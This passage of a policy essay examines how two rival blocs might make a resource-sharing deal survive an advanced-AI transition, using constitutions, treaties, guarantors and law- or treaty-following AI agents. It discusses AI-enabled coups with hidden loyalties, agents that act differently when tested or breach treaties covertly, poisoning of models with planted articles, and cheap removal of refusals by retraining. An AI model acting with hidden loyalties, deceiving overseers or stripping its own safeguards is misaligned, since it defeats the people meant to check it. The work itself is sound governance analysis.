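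Elkins and colleagues trace the end of most constitutions to ambitious leaders. A leader constrained by a constitution weighs the gain from breaking it against the chance that others will resist, and wars and crises tend to raise the gain. Getúlio Vargas, for example, could not stand for re-election in Brazil in 1938, so in 1937 he declared the constitution void and issued another. A rapid transition to advanced AI would be a crisis that raises the gain from breaking a constitution.

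They also find that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend, because a leader who can change the text has less need to discard it. Ginsburg and Melton credit flexibility for the survival of Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814 (The Local, *Norway's constitution beats US rival*, 2014). Entrenching the compromise may therefore shorten the constitution's life. Leaving it easy to amend helps the constitution survive, but by letting the compromise be changed. The blocs could try to entrench only the split and the ban and leave everything else easy to amend, but those two clauses are the ones a victorious A would most want to change.

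Wording also goes out of date. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. A clause about "digital minds" or "half of all resources" could look equally dated once people know what minds can be made of and what counts as a resource.

The figures measure how long documents survive, which can differ from how long their bargains last. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found that a replacement correlated at 0.53 with its predecessor, against 0.98 for a text before and after a year of amendments. Some terms therefore outlive the constitution that first contained them. Others lose effect while the constitution remains formally in force, as El Salvador's ban on re-election did.

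Rulers who are about to lose power and want protection afterwards have much the same problem as Bloc B. General Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution for Chile provided for unelected senators, and reformers did not abolish those seats until 2005, fifteen years after he left the presidency. But Pinochet still commanded the army for the first eight of those years, until 1998, whereas Bloc B would keep 1 unit.

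### What happens when nobody has to obey

The successes among these cases, and the model that explains them, depend on rulers needing other people to carry guns, collect taxes and process orders. A ruler who wants followers must also persuade them that they will be rewarded, and one way to do that is to accept a court or council through which they could remove the ruler. Rulers therefore accept limits on their power partly because they need help.

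On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly votes to end it. While soldiers were in the building, 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted unanimously to do so, and Yoon lifted martial law within hours. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done it. The clause gave everyone a clear rule to defend, but it would have had little effect if the soldiers had cleared the chamber before the vote.

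AI could remove the need for that commander. Forethought summarises three dangers from an earlier article on AI-enabled coups. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader rather than to an institution, they could hide that loyalty so that nobody can detect it, and a small group could gain sole access to AI that is good at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. Even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies, partly because a general strike would then have no force.

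Partial automation can also have this effect. If nine tenths of Bloc A's forces are machines that obey the president, the president would still command nine tenths of the army even if every human officer refused to obey. Officers who realize this have less reason to refuse, so the human part of the army may become more obedient as it shrinks.

The constitutional route is especially vulnerable if Bloc A gains a decisive advantage over Bloc B and automates its forces. The advantage would leave B unable to punish a breach, and automation would leave A's own citizens unable to stop one, including those who believed in the deal.

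### Government AI that obeys the law

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue for AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) that refuse illegal orders and will not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They think such agents matter most in government. Lawsuits and prosecutions already restrain officials poorly, because officials have immunities and can hope for pardons. An agent that only does what its user wants would also lack a conscience and a human official's fear of prison and disgrace. The law would therefore have to restrain it in advance, through its design.

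Law has some advantages over morality as a standard for these agents. Statutes, constitutions and past cases form a fairly definite list of sources, and courts can settle disputes about them. Law also suits two blocs that disagree about morality, because they need only agree on a text. A's agents would then refuse to seize B's half for as long as the text forbade it.

Such agents might even do better than people. The officer in the earlier example hesitated because she did not know what the others would do. If every machine in A's army runs on a model that reliably refuses illegal orders, each will refuse regardless of what the others do, and the coordination problem disappears. But this uniformity is dangerous if the model is wrong. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that agents throughout a legal system may run on just a few models, so that they share the same biases and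 fail together.

Developers would also have to build these agents properly. O'Keefe and colleagues say that developers do not yet know how to make agents reliably do what their users intend, and obedience to law is no easier. Kolt notes that an advanced agent might avoid open violations but commit ones that people cannot detect, and that current agents often behave differently when they recognise a test. Bloc B would have to trust that Bloc A had trained its whole army honestly and would not retrain it after winning. Forethought suggests buying military AI from several providers and putting it under several branches of government. This would make it harder for one leader to change every system secretly, although a united Bloc A could still order all the providers to change their systems.

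The more basic objection is that an agent needs some way of knowing what the law is. One option, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, is to have it predict what a court would decide, but then whoever controls the courts controls what the agent will do.

El Salvador illustrates the difficulty. If law-following agents had run its electoral office, they should have refused to register Bukele for a second consecutive term until September 2021, when the country's highest constitutional judges ruled that he could run. After that, they should have accepted him. The agents could have made a difference only earlier, in May, when the Assembly dismissed the previous judges, who ruled their own dismissal unconstitutional the same day. An agent that treated those judges as the court would have refused to help install their replacements, while an agent that treated the replacements as the court would have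 helped. An agent cannot determine which group of judges is the court by predicting what the court will decide.

AI may also take over judges' work. Kolt expects agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the law that governs agents, and calls the attempt to steer them by such law "dizzyingly circular". Companies and governments that control the agents could gain enormous legal power. A government that chose the model running A's courts could change the model instead of dismissing judges.

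If Bloc A amended the constitution by the proper procedure and awarded itself Bloc B's half, law-following agents that had previously enforced the split would enforce the amendment instead. B would be worse off than under human officials, who enforce bad laws slowly and sometimes not at all. Kolt fears that machines could enforce every law perfectly, leaving no room for civil disobedience.

The blocs could try to prevent this by telling the agents to follow the constitution as it stood at the signing, whatever later courts or legislatures decide. The agents would then be enforcing A's agreement with its rival rather than A's current law, and somebody other than A's courts would have to interpret that agreement.

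## Treaties and outside guarantors

If the blocs are separate states, they can sign a treaty to put their agreement beyond the reach of either side's courts and voters. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets most of the rules for treaties, bars a state from citing its own law as an excuse for breaking one. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, both parties must consent to any change in its terms. Even if Bloc A's parliament voted to take B's half and A's highest court approved, A's obligations to B would stay the same.

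No world government enforces treaties, so states keep them for other reasons. Often each side complies because the other will stop if it doesn't. If a state breaks a treaty, others may refuse to sign new ones with it, cut off its trade or freeze its assets. A guarantor, an outside power that has promised to defend the terms, may also intervene. All of these pressures work only if somebody else can give or withhold something the treaty-breaker wants.

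Britain's dispute with Iceland over cod fishing shows how much depends on that leverage. In 1961 Britain accepted a 12-mile Icelandic fishing zone, and in return Iceland agreed that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, could rule on any further extension. Ten years later Iceland announced that it would extend the zone to 50 miles. According to a summary of the ICJ's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), Iceland sent nobody to the hearing, and the judges decided by 14 votes to 1 that they could hear the case. The following year they ruled in Britain's favour, but Iceland ignored the ruling and went on to claim 200 miles. Despite the ruling and its far larger navy, Britain gave way in 1976, partly because Iceland was threatening to close an air base that NATO needed.

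The UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but any of its five permanent members can veto the attempt. The United States did so in 1986, after losing a case to Nicaragua.

### Lawful ways out of a treaty

Many treaties have an exit clause. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let the United States or the Soviet Union leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June. A similar clause would let Bloc A leave as soon as it had won. If the blocs omit an exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally allows withdrawal only if the parties evidently meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. To remove doubt, the blocs should state in the treaty that neither side may ever withdraw.

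The parties can also end a treaty by mutual consent. If A wins, it might try to extract that consent from B, but under the Convention an agreement obtained through the unlawful use or threat of force is void.

A serious breach by one side entitles the other to suspend or end the treaty. This remedy is useful between equals, because each has something to withhold. But if A seized everything, the right to stop respecting A's half would not help B, which could not enter that half anyway.

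The exit that looks most useful to a winner is Article 62, on a "fundamental change of circumstances". A state may invoke such a change only if all of these hold:

- the parties did not foresee it
- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent to the treaty
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed

Even then, a state cannot use the rule to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change.

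The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had signed a treaty in 1977 to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work and in 1992 tried to end the treaty with six days' notice. It pointed out that communism had collapsed in both countries, the project now looked less profitable, and people knew more about the environmental damage. The judges replied that the political system had not been an essential basis for a plan to produce energy and control floods, that the fall in profits did not transform the obligations, and that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. They added that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases.

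By that standard, Bloc A would probably fail on the first condition, because the blocs are signing in the expectation that one of them will pull far ahead, and they can say so in the preamble. A has a better argument on the second. It would not have signed without roughly even odds, and the balance of power is much closer to the purpose of this treaty than communism was to the purpose of a dam. On the third, A could say that it expected to give up a modest amount and now has to give up 5,000 units, but the treaty promised half of whatever there turned out to be, and that share has not changed.

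The Icelandic case would also count against Bloc A. Iceland argued that it no longer owed Britain anything because other countries had come to accept the 12-mile limit. The court answered that Iceland had to keep its side of the deal because it had already received the benefits. Bloc A likewise already had years of insurance against losing.

B could strengthen its position further by having the treaty describe the split as a boundary, which Article 62 protects absolutely. But this would conflict with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from claiming territory in space, so the blocs would need to change that treaty or find a way around it.

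A plea that circumstances have changed sometimes succeeds. Kokott and Hoffmeister, in *A. Racke GMBH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz*, report a 1998 judgment in which the European Community's court upheld the suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia, which had broken up in war. The transition to advanced AI could produce something equally unexpected, such as a source of energy that neither bloc had imagined, and bloc A might then have a fair case for reopening part of the deal.

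Under the Convention (FCDO 1980), a state that wants to use Article 62 must also notify the other party and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months for objections. If B objected and they found no solution within a year, either could call in a conciliation commission, which can only make proposals. A could have taken B's half long before the commission reported.

So the law is mostly on B's side, and a clear legal position would make it harder for A to present a seizure as something else. But a ruling that a treaty is still in force does not ensure that the parties carry it out. In 1997 the judges ruled that the 1977 treaty still bound Hungary, but Hungary never built its main dam.

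### Hong Kong and Ukraine

The Sino-British Joint Declaration is a promise by a state that later became much stronger. In December 1984 Britain agreed to hand over Hong Kong on 1 July 1997. China declared that the territory would have a high degree of autonomy, keep its capitalist economy and its freedoms of speech, press and assembly, and have courts with the final say over its own cases. All this was to stay unchanged for 50 years. The two governments registered the declaration with the UN as a treaty.

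At market exchange rates, Britain's economy was then nearly twice the size of China's. By 2020 China's was more than five times the size of Britain's. Hong Kong also mattered less to China, because its output had fallen from about 18 per cent of the mainland's in 1997 to under 3 per cent.

China kept most of the arrangement for some twenty years. In June 2020, after a year of mass protests in Hong Kong, Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory without going through its legislature. In 2021 it cut the directly elected seats in that legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and began to vet every candidate. Britain declared China to be in "ongoing non-compliance" with the treaty. China denies any breach. A foreign ministry spokesman said in 2017 that the declaration was a historical document with no practical significance, and Chinese officials maintain that the promises in it were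 China's own statement of policy and that Britain has no right to supervise them.

Britain suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and offered visas to millions of residents. It could not take China to the International Court of Justice, because the Sino-British Joint Declaration has no clause allowing this and China does not otherwise accept the court's authority.

The shift in power only partly explains why China broke its promise. Britain could not have defended Hong Kong in 1984 either, and its lease on most of the territory was about to run out. The protests and a change of leadership in Beijing also mattered. But China kept the promise while Hong Kong's separate system was worth a great deal to it, and broke the promise once that value had shrunk. Bloc B should expect Bloc A to do the same.

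Ukraine, the weaker side in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, helped bring about the shift in power by agreeing to give up its nuclear weapons. The breakup of the Soviet Union had left it with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest stock in the world. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if anyone questioned these commitments. They also promised to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons or threatened to. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

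Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. When Ukraine called for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum in March 2014, Russia's foreign minister declined to take part. Ukraine, the United States and Britain say that Russia broke the memorandum. Russia has replied, among other things, that its only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons and that it never promised to keep an unwilling region inside Ukraine. Vladimir Putin also suggested that Ukraine's 2014 revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing.

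Ukraine gave up less than the number of warheads suggests, because Moscow held the launch codes. The Budapest Memorandum also fell short of a guarantee. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" so that nobody could read the text as a promise to send troops, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States and Britain later sent Ukraine a great deal of weapons and money, but they had strong reasons of their own to resist Russia, so it is hard to say how much the memorandum added.

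A promise to consult commits a guarantor to almost nothing, so Bloc B should ask for a treaty that specifies what each guarantor must do, and when. Under the Vienna Convention, an outside state takes on such a duty only by accepting it in writing. After that, the duty can be cancelled only if all the parties and the outside state agree. Bloc A therefore could not lawfully buy off a guarantor without B's consent, whereas Schelling's seller could buy off the third party to the bet.

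### Ikenberry's case for a winner that restrains itself

Neither Russia nor China tried very hard to reassure the party it had made promises to. *After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, studies war winners that did try. A state that emerges from a great war far stronger than the others can dominate them, withdraw, or build institutions that limit its own power along with theirs. Ikenberry calls the third option "strategic restraint" and argues that it can serve the winner's interests.

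The winner gains in two ways. Willing partners are easier to hold than subdued ones, which need garrisons and will look for chances to rebel. The winner can also set rules while it is strongest that will still favour it after its lead has shrunk. Weaker states accept its leadership because the institutions give them a say and some protection against domination and abandonment. As with constitutions, leaving becomes harder as people build their plans around the rules.

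Ikenberry's best example is the United States after 1945. It had by some estimates almost half of the world's output and, for four years, the only atomic bombs. It could have imposed far harsher terms on Western Europe and Japan, but it promised to defend them and helped set up the International Monetary Fund, NATO, and a trade system based on common rules. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this kind of restraint because outsiders can watch their debates and lobby their politicians, which makes sudden betrayal harder.

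This is the most encouraging precedent for the blocs, because a very strong state kept to limits for decades when it had other options. Recent American conduct makes it less encouraging. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. It has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body since 2017, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. In 2025 President Donald Trump put tariffs on Canada and Mexico despite a trade agreement he had signed, and refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally.

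The theory does not easily explain this record. A state whose lead is shrinking should value institutions more, since it will soon need their protection, yet the United States turned against them as China caught up. One explanation is that today's leaders are of a different type from the founders of those institutions. Ikenberry himself wrote in 2017 that the most powerful state had begun to sabotage the order it created.

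Other states' leverage still mattered. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China retaliated with tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need. Within weeks both governments had cut their new tariffs sharply. The European Union, which relies on American forces for its defence, accepted a tariff of 15 per cent on most of its exports that July and did not retaliate.

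A decisive advantage would remove both of Ikenberry's reasons for restraint. Bloc A would not expect its lead to shrink, so it would not need rules to protect it later. B's willing cooperation would also save it little effort. Ruling a hostile population takes soldiers, but B's half consists of untouched galaxies with nobody living there to rebel.

### What guarantors achieved in civil wars

Civil wars are a closer parallel to B's position, because a peace settlement usually requires at least one side to hand over its weapons and then live under a government that may be run by its enemies. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) studied 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. Only 20 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Most of the rest ended when one side surrendered, fled or was destroyed.

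Walter found that the usual explanations, such as ethnic hatred or irreconcilable goals, did not account for the difference. The two sides often agreed on terms, but neither dared to disarm first. When an outside power promised to enforce the settlement, negotiations always succeeded, whatever the two sides had been fighting about. Without a guarantee, they usually failed. Walter counted a settlement as successful if it kept the peace for at least five years.

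This pattern may arise partly because outside powers prefer to guarantee a peace that already looks likely to last, and some settlements might have survived without help. The sample is also small, with only about eight successes. Still, the finding fits the commitment problem, since the guarantor protects a side that has disarmed and cannot protect itself.

Walter also argues that a guarantee is believable only if the outside power has its own interest in keeping the promise, is willing to use force, and is strong enough to punish whichever side cheats. It should also be able to show its resolve, for example by stationing troops where any attack would hit them. The blocs could give each guarantor an interest in the deal by granting it a share of resources that it would lose if the deal collapsed, and they could arrange for guarantors to station forces on both sides. But they cannot ensure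 that an outsider stays strong enough to punish A once A has pulled ahead of everyone else. Five years of protection would also be of little use to B if the contest for dominance lasts ten.

### AI agreements at the end of 2026

Governments have signed several international texts on AI, but none divides future resources or restrains a state that gains a decisive advantage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews efforts up to early 2025 and notes that many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. One exception, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, is a legally binding treaty, but it has no penalties and does not cover national defence.

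The declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit had wide support but little content. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, while the United States and Britain did not join.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is more specific. Its signatories commit to developing a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publishing non-sensitive results, and sharing warnings of serious incidents. Companies promise to build ways to shut down their models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) sets no deadlines or penalties. On incident reports, the parties commit only to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

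The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories to the Paris Call, among them Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the document has no means of enforcement. For the blocs, the absence of these signatories matters even more than the lack of penalties, because the states most likely to gain a decisive advantage have made no commitments.

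Britain hopes to go further with a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have good reason to believe that AI is a force for good. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact could bind the states that matter most. It is still only a proposal, with no agreed text or means of enforcement. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

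Researchers have proposed much stronger treaties. Scholefield and colleagues would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and would let an international network of safety institutes halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Earlier proposals put the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A power to halt development would be an enforceable term if states obeyed it, and it could slow a race between the blocs, but it would not require the winner to share.

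### When outsiders can no longer impose a cost

A treaty with guarantors could work while Bloc A is ahead but still vulnerable. Suppose five outside powers together would have an even chance of defeating A. If A expected them to act, and defeat would leave it with almost nothing, then on the figures used earlier it would have reason to keep the deal even if it valued every unit equally. A might offer the five part of B's half to stay out. But if A can pay them only after it has won, they have as much reason to doubt that promise as B has to doubt the treaty. They can also see that A might turn on them next.

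Each of the five would prefer the other four to do the fighting, and all would be tempted to wait for clearer evidence. That evidence may never come, since A can outgrow everyone without breaking any rule. The treaty would therefore need an early trigger, such as a limit on how far either bloc may pull ahead.

The blocs could instead sign a treaty for a fixed term of perhaps twenty years and then renegotiate, but Forethought warns that each side might race to strengthen its position before the term expires.

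Once A's advantage is decisive, the odds of defeating it are close to zero, so the guarantors' promises deter A no more than B's own threats do. Sanctions and a bad reputation no longer hurt A either. China in 2020 and the United States in 2025 were both far from having such an advantage, and each still broke promises when the likely consequences seemed bearable.

To enforce the treaty after Bloc A wins, a guarantor would have to be stronger than Bloc A. No existing state can promise to be, though rivals might build such an enforcer together. Otherwise, resistance would have to come from AI agents inside Bloc A that refuse to help it break the treaty.

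## AI agents that refuse to break the agreement

States and companies need agents to carry out any breach of a deal, and more and more of those agents are AI systems. The blocs could therefore build their compromise into these systems, as a limit on what each one will do for its owner.

Cullen O'Keefe, the first author of the workshop report on law-following AI, had earlier described how AI agents without such a limit could wreck a deal. In *Law-Following AI 3*, two leading AI firms consider splitting the profits from advanced AI, provided that both adopt minimum safety measures. The split would remove much of their reason to race. But the first firm worries that the second will build an agent to maximise its own share value. That agent could create another agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques to the shareholders. Because the money might never pass through the second firm, the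 first would struggle to claim its half even if it found out. The agent could also corrupt the courts, so that a good legal claim would cost more to pursue than it was worth. All of this could happen without orders from the second firm's managers. O'Keefe thinks the deal would probably fail.

The proposed remedy is a contract with six clauses:

| What the firms agree | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
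| Every advanced agent that either firm trains, uses, deploys or benefits from will follow the law | A firm profiting from a lawless agent that it does not formally own |
| A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, may examine the agents and their development | False claims about the agents, and spying under cover of inspection |
| Each firm tells its agents to assume that the contract binds them | An agent concluding that the contract binds only the firm |
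| Each firm makes all its agents give full effect to the contract | Other agents doing what the advanced ones refuse to do |
| In a dispute, neither firm uses AI unless the other has free and equal access to it | One firm's AI lawyers overwhelming the other firm |
| Any ambiguity counts in favour of tighter limits on the agents and their owners | Agents exploiting loopholes |

Under these terms, the second firm's agent could not hide earnings or corrupt a court. O'Keefe expects the contract to give both firms much more assurance than they would otherwise have, though it would not be watertight.

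The firms have one advantage over the blocs because they operate under a state whose laws neither firm controls. Bloc A can rewrite its own laws once it has won, so its agents would have to follow a text that A cannot change alone.

### Agents tied to a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose agents that carry out their owner's instructions loyally, except where doing so would breach a named treaty. That treaty is mostly an ordinary agreement between states, together with any court or other body the parties set up to interpret it. Developers build the treaty's text into the checks the agent runs before acting. The agent does not sign the treaty, and it does not need to respect the law or fear punishment.

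In one version, the agent first looks for clauses that a goal or a planned step might breach. It works out what each clause could plausibly mean and, if the text is unclear, consults other legal rules or the rulings of the treaty's court. It then estimates the chance that the action would be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk the parties have agreed to accept. If the chance exceeds that level, the agent refuses and may suggest another course.

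The accepted level of risk matters a great deal when there are many agents. If a million agents each take one action a day with a 1 per cent chance of being a breach, the parties should expect 10,000 breaches a day. But a level of zero would stop the agents from doing almost anything, since hardly any action is certain to be lawful. The blocs could set a very low level for irreversible acts, such as launching a fleet toward B's half, and a higher one for everything else.

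An agent that reasons well might also find an argument that the treaty does not apply to it. Private citizens, for example, have no direct duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it binds states. The blocs can close this loophole by naming the agents in the text, much as the third clause of the firms' contract does. They also have to decide whose agents the treaty covers. If it covers only those of A's armed forces, A can give the same order to agents at its space agency or a private contractor.

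Maas and Olasunkanmi think such agents could reduce the need for intrusive inspections. Without them, inspectors checking compliance with an AI treaty might have to watch what a state tells its agents to do, which could expose the state's secrets. Fear of that exposure has undermined arms control agreements before. If A's agents refuse unlawful orders, B needs to know only that A built them properly and is running only those agents. B can then check compliance without reading A's orders, though this narrower question is still hard to answer.

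### Why loyal agents can make promises less credible

Even if Bloc A means to keep its word, it has a reason to want treaty-following agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that agents that are loyal to their owner but ignore the law, which they call "henchmen", make a state's promises harder to believe.

An AI henchman lacks a human official's conscience and fear of punishment. It is also less likely to leak the plan to the press and may be better at hiding what it did. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

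A henchman may also break the treaty without orders, because it calculates that a breach would benefit its owner. Bloc B would then see the breach without knowing whether A's leaders wanted it, and might assume that they did. To reassure B, A's leaders would therefore have to show what their agents will do, as well as being honest themselves.

This is a strong argument for installing treaty-following agents before anyone has won, but once A has a decisive advantage, it no longer needs B to trust it. Maas and Olasunkanmi nevertheless suggest that these agents could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. That would be true only if the agents' limits covered every route to a breach and A could not remove them.

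### What Bloc A's agents would have to refuse

Under the blocs' deal, A's agents would have to refuse at least these orders:

- to occupy, mine or build in B's half of space, or to prepare an expedition there
- to attack B, or any inspectors and guarantors
- to create suffering minds anywhere, including in A's own half
- to hide resources that count toward the split
- to bribe or threaten the people who interpret the treaty
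- to remove these limits from any agent, or to build new agents without them

A could try to get around the list by dividing a forbidden job among several agents. One agent designs a long-range engine, another plots courses to distant galaxies, and a third loads the cargo. Each task may be lawful on its own. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent might conclude that only the others are breaking the treaty. The blocs could require every agent to find out what a project is for before joining it, but this would slow ordinary work and spread A's secrets among more agents.

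Some orders are hard to classify even for an agent that knows the whole plan. Suppose A wants to create a billion minds that will live happily for a thousand years but will grieve whenever a friend dies. The treaty bans "suffering minds" without further detail. An agent that follows the letter of the treaty might refuse, because a grieving mind suffers, while one that follows the treaty's purpose might go ahead, because the blocs mainly wanted to stop people from creating miserable minds as cheap labour or for extortion. O'Keefe and colleagues list the choice between letter and purpose among the questions that designers of law-following AI still have to answer.

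The sixth clause of the firms' contract would settle the case in favour of the tighter limit. B would lose little under that rule, because it has no wish to fill space with minds, but A might lose most of what it hoped to do with its half. A could reasonably accept the rule for disputes about the boundary and reject it for disputes about the ban.

### Who decides what the treaty means

AI systems have become much better at legal reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues report that an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025, while an earlier model earned no better than a B in 2022. But being good at legal reasoning does not settle which rules of interpretation an agent should use, or whose reading should prevail when two agents disagree.

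By default, the agents would interpret the agreement using the rules in the Vienna Convention. Under these rules, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter may consult the records of the negotiations. Those records might show, for instance, that the blocs meant to ban only lives that contain more suffering than happiness.

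These rules leave room for bias. A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a clause, while a government's own lawyers often look for a defensible reading that suits their client. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that gave no weight to their interests. Common training methods may add to the bias, because they can teach a model to give answers its users like. A's agents might therefore approve the grieving minds while B's agents call them a breach.

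Reading an agent's written reasoning may not expose the bias. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about unwritten rules of international law. The models described the correct method for identifying such rules but had actually relied on a general search of the literature. The blocs could instead test the agents on many cases until both sides accept the answers. This would show how the agents behave in the tests, but an agent might still behave differently when nobody is watching.

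Because the Vienna rules count later practice, A could also plant false evidence of it. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least 33 per cent of the time. A could similarly fill the public record with false stories about B tolerating minds that grieve. Agents that consulted only an authenticated archive would be harder to mislead.

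The Vienna Convention also lets parties give terms a special meaning, so the blocs could define "suffering mind" for themselves. They could then set up a tribunal whose rulings every agent has to follow. The tribunal could rule on imagined cases before any agent meets a real one, while both blocs are still free to walk away. Drafters could also answer many foreseeable disputes in the treaty itself, making it far longer than human officials could apply, though a longer text may contain more contradictions. There is some evidence that this kind of preparation helps. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues got promising early results from rewriting rules to make them less ambiguous and from giving models principles of interpretation like those that judges use.

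The agreement's text can't cover every case, so the tribunal would have to keep interpreting it after A had won. A could then threaten the judges or replace them, as El Salvador's Assembly replaced the judges of its constitutional chamber. If the agents obeyed every new ruling, A would only have to capture the tribunal to escape the agreement, but if they obeyed only rulings from before A's victory, nobody could correct a mistake. The blocs could freeze the rulings on the split, since a boundary needs little interpretation, and let the tribunal keep ruling on the ban, where discoveries about minds may matter. This would let the tribunal keep the ban up to date, but B would run the risk that A captures the tribunal and uses it to weaken the ban.

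### Retraining the agents

The more serious weakness is that bloc A may be able to change the agents themselves. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who holds them can change that behaviour by training the model further. Bloc A, or companies under its control, would normally hold the weights of A's agents. Patell and Guest note that a holder can cheaply undo the training that developers often use to make models refuse requests.

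Most of the public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models are a useful guide because A would have the same access to its own models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them, including five with added protection against tampering. The researchers altered every model so that it complied with harmful requests while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help with a harmful request, every altered model scored at least 0.74.

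Hossain and colleagues applied seven specialised defences to three models and found none that withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. One protected model in the main test was somewhat harder to corrupt, but it scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected version. A carefully adjusted defence did better against a deliberately weakened attack, cutting one model's score for harmful answers from 0.56 to 0.07. Developers of defences have often reported that their models resist thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but outside testers have found that the best resist only several hundred.

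People outside laboratories remove safeguards too. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper counts 7,000 models with deliberately removed safeguards. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 finds that safeguards in general are improving but still have significant limitations, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Hossain and colleagues worked mostly with small models, although the two larger ones they tried were about as easy to alter. They studied refusals of harmful requests in general, and nobody has run the same test on an agent trained to follow a treaty. But developers would probably create both kinds of refusal in similar ways, so B has little reason to expect treaty-following to be harder to weaken. Even harmless retraining weakened the safeguards in these tests, so an honest Bloc A could accidentally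 weaken its agents' limits during a routine update.

A can therefore undo the device easily and without anyone else's help. It would not have to replace its agents, because retraining removes only their refusals. The agents could decline to help with the retraining, but that would stop A only if it had no human engineers able to do the work and no unrestricted model in storage. To prevent this, an outside party could hold the weights, as long as A could not seize them after winning. Special hardware that runs only unaltered weights might also work, if B could verify that A had no other hardware.

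Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that retraining cannot bring out a hidden ability. Hossain and colleagues did not study this approach, which may be more durable than teaching a model to refuse. But it would work poorly for the blocs, because A needs much the same knowledge to settle its own half of space as to seize B's.

Limits that A can remove still have some value. Retraining takes time and skilled people, so a leader could not order a seizure on impulse, and one of the engineers might warn B. B and its guarantors could then respond if A's lead was not yet decisive. Patell and Guest make a similar case for including respect for other countries' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want a model to behave. Including it would signal good intentions even if people in the United States could easily get around it.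 They consider turning such a document into a guarantee much more ambitious.

### What people could do with the agents' inventions

The gap that Patell and Guest identify in foreclosure guarantees would remain even if nobody retrained the agents and they all followed the treaty perfectly, because people could still use the agents' inventions against B.

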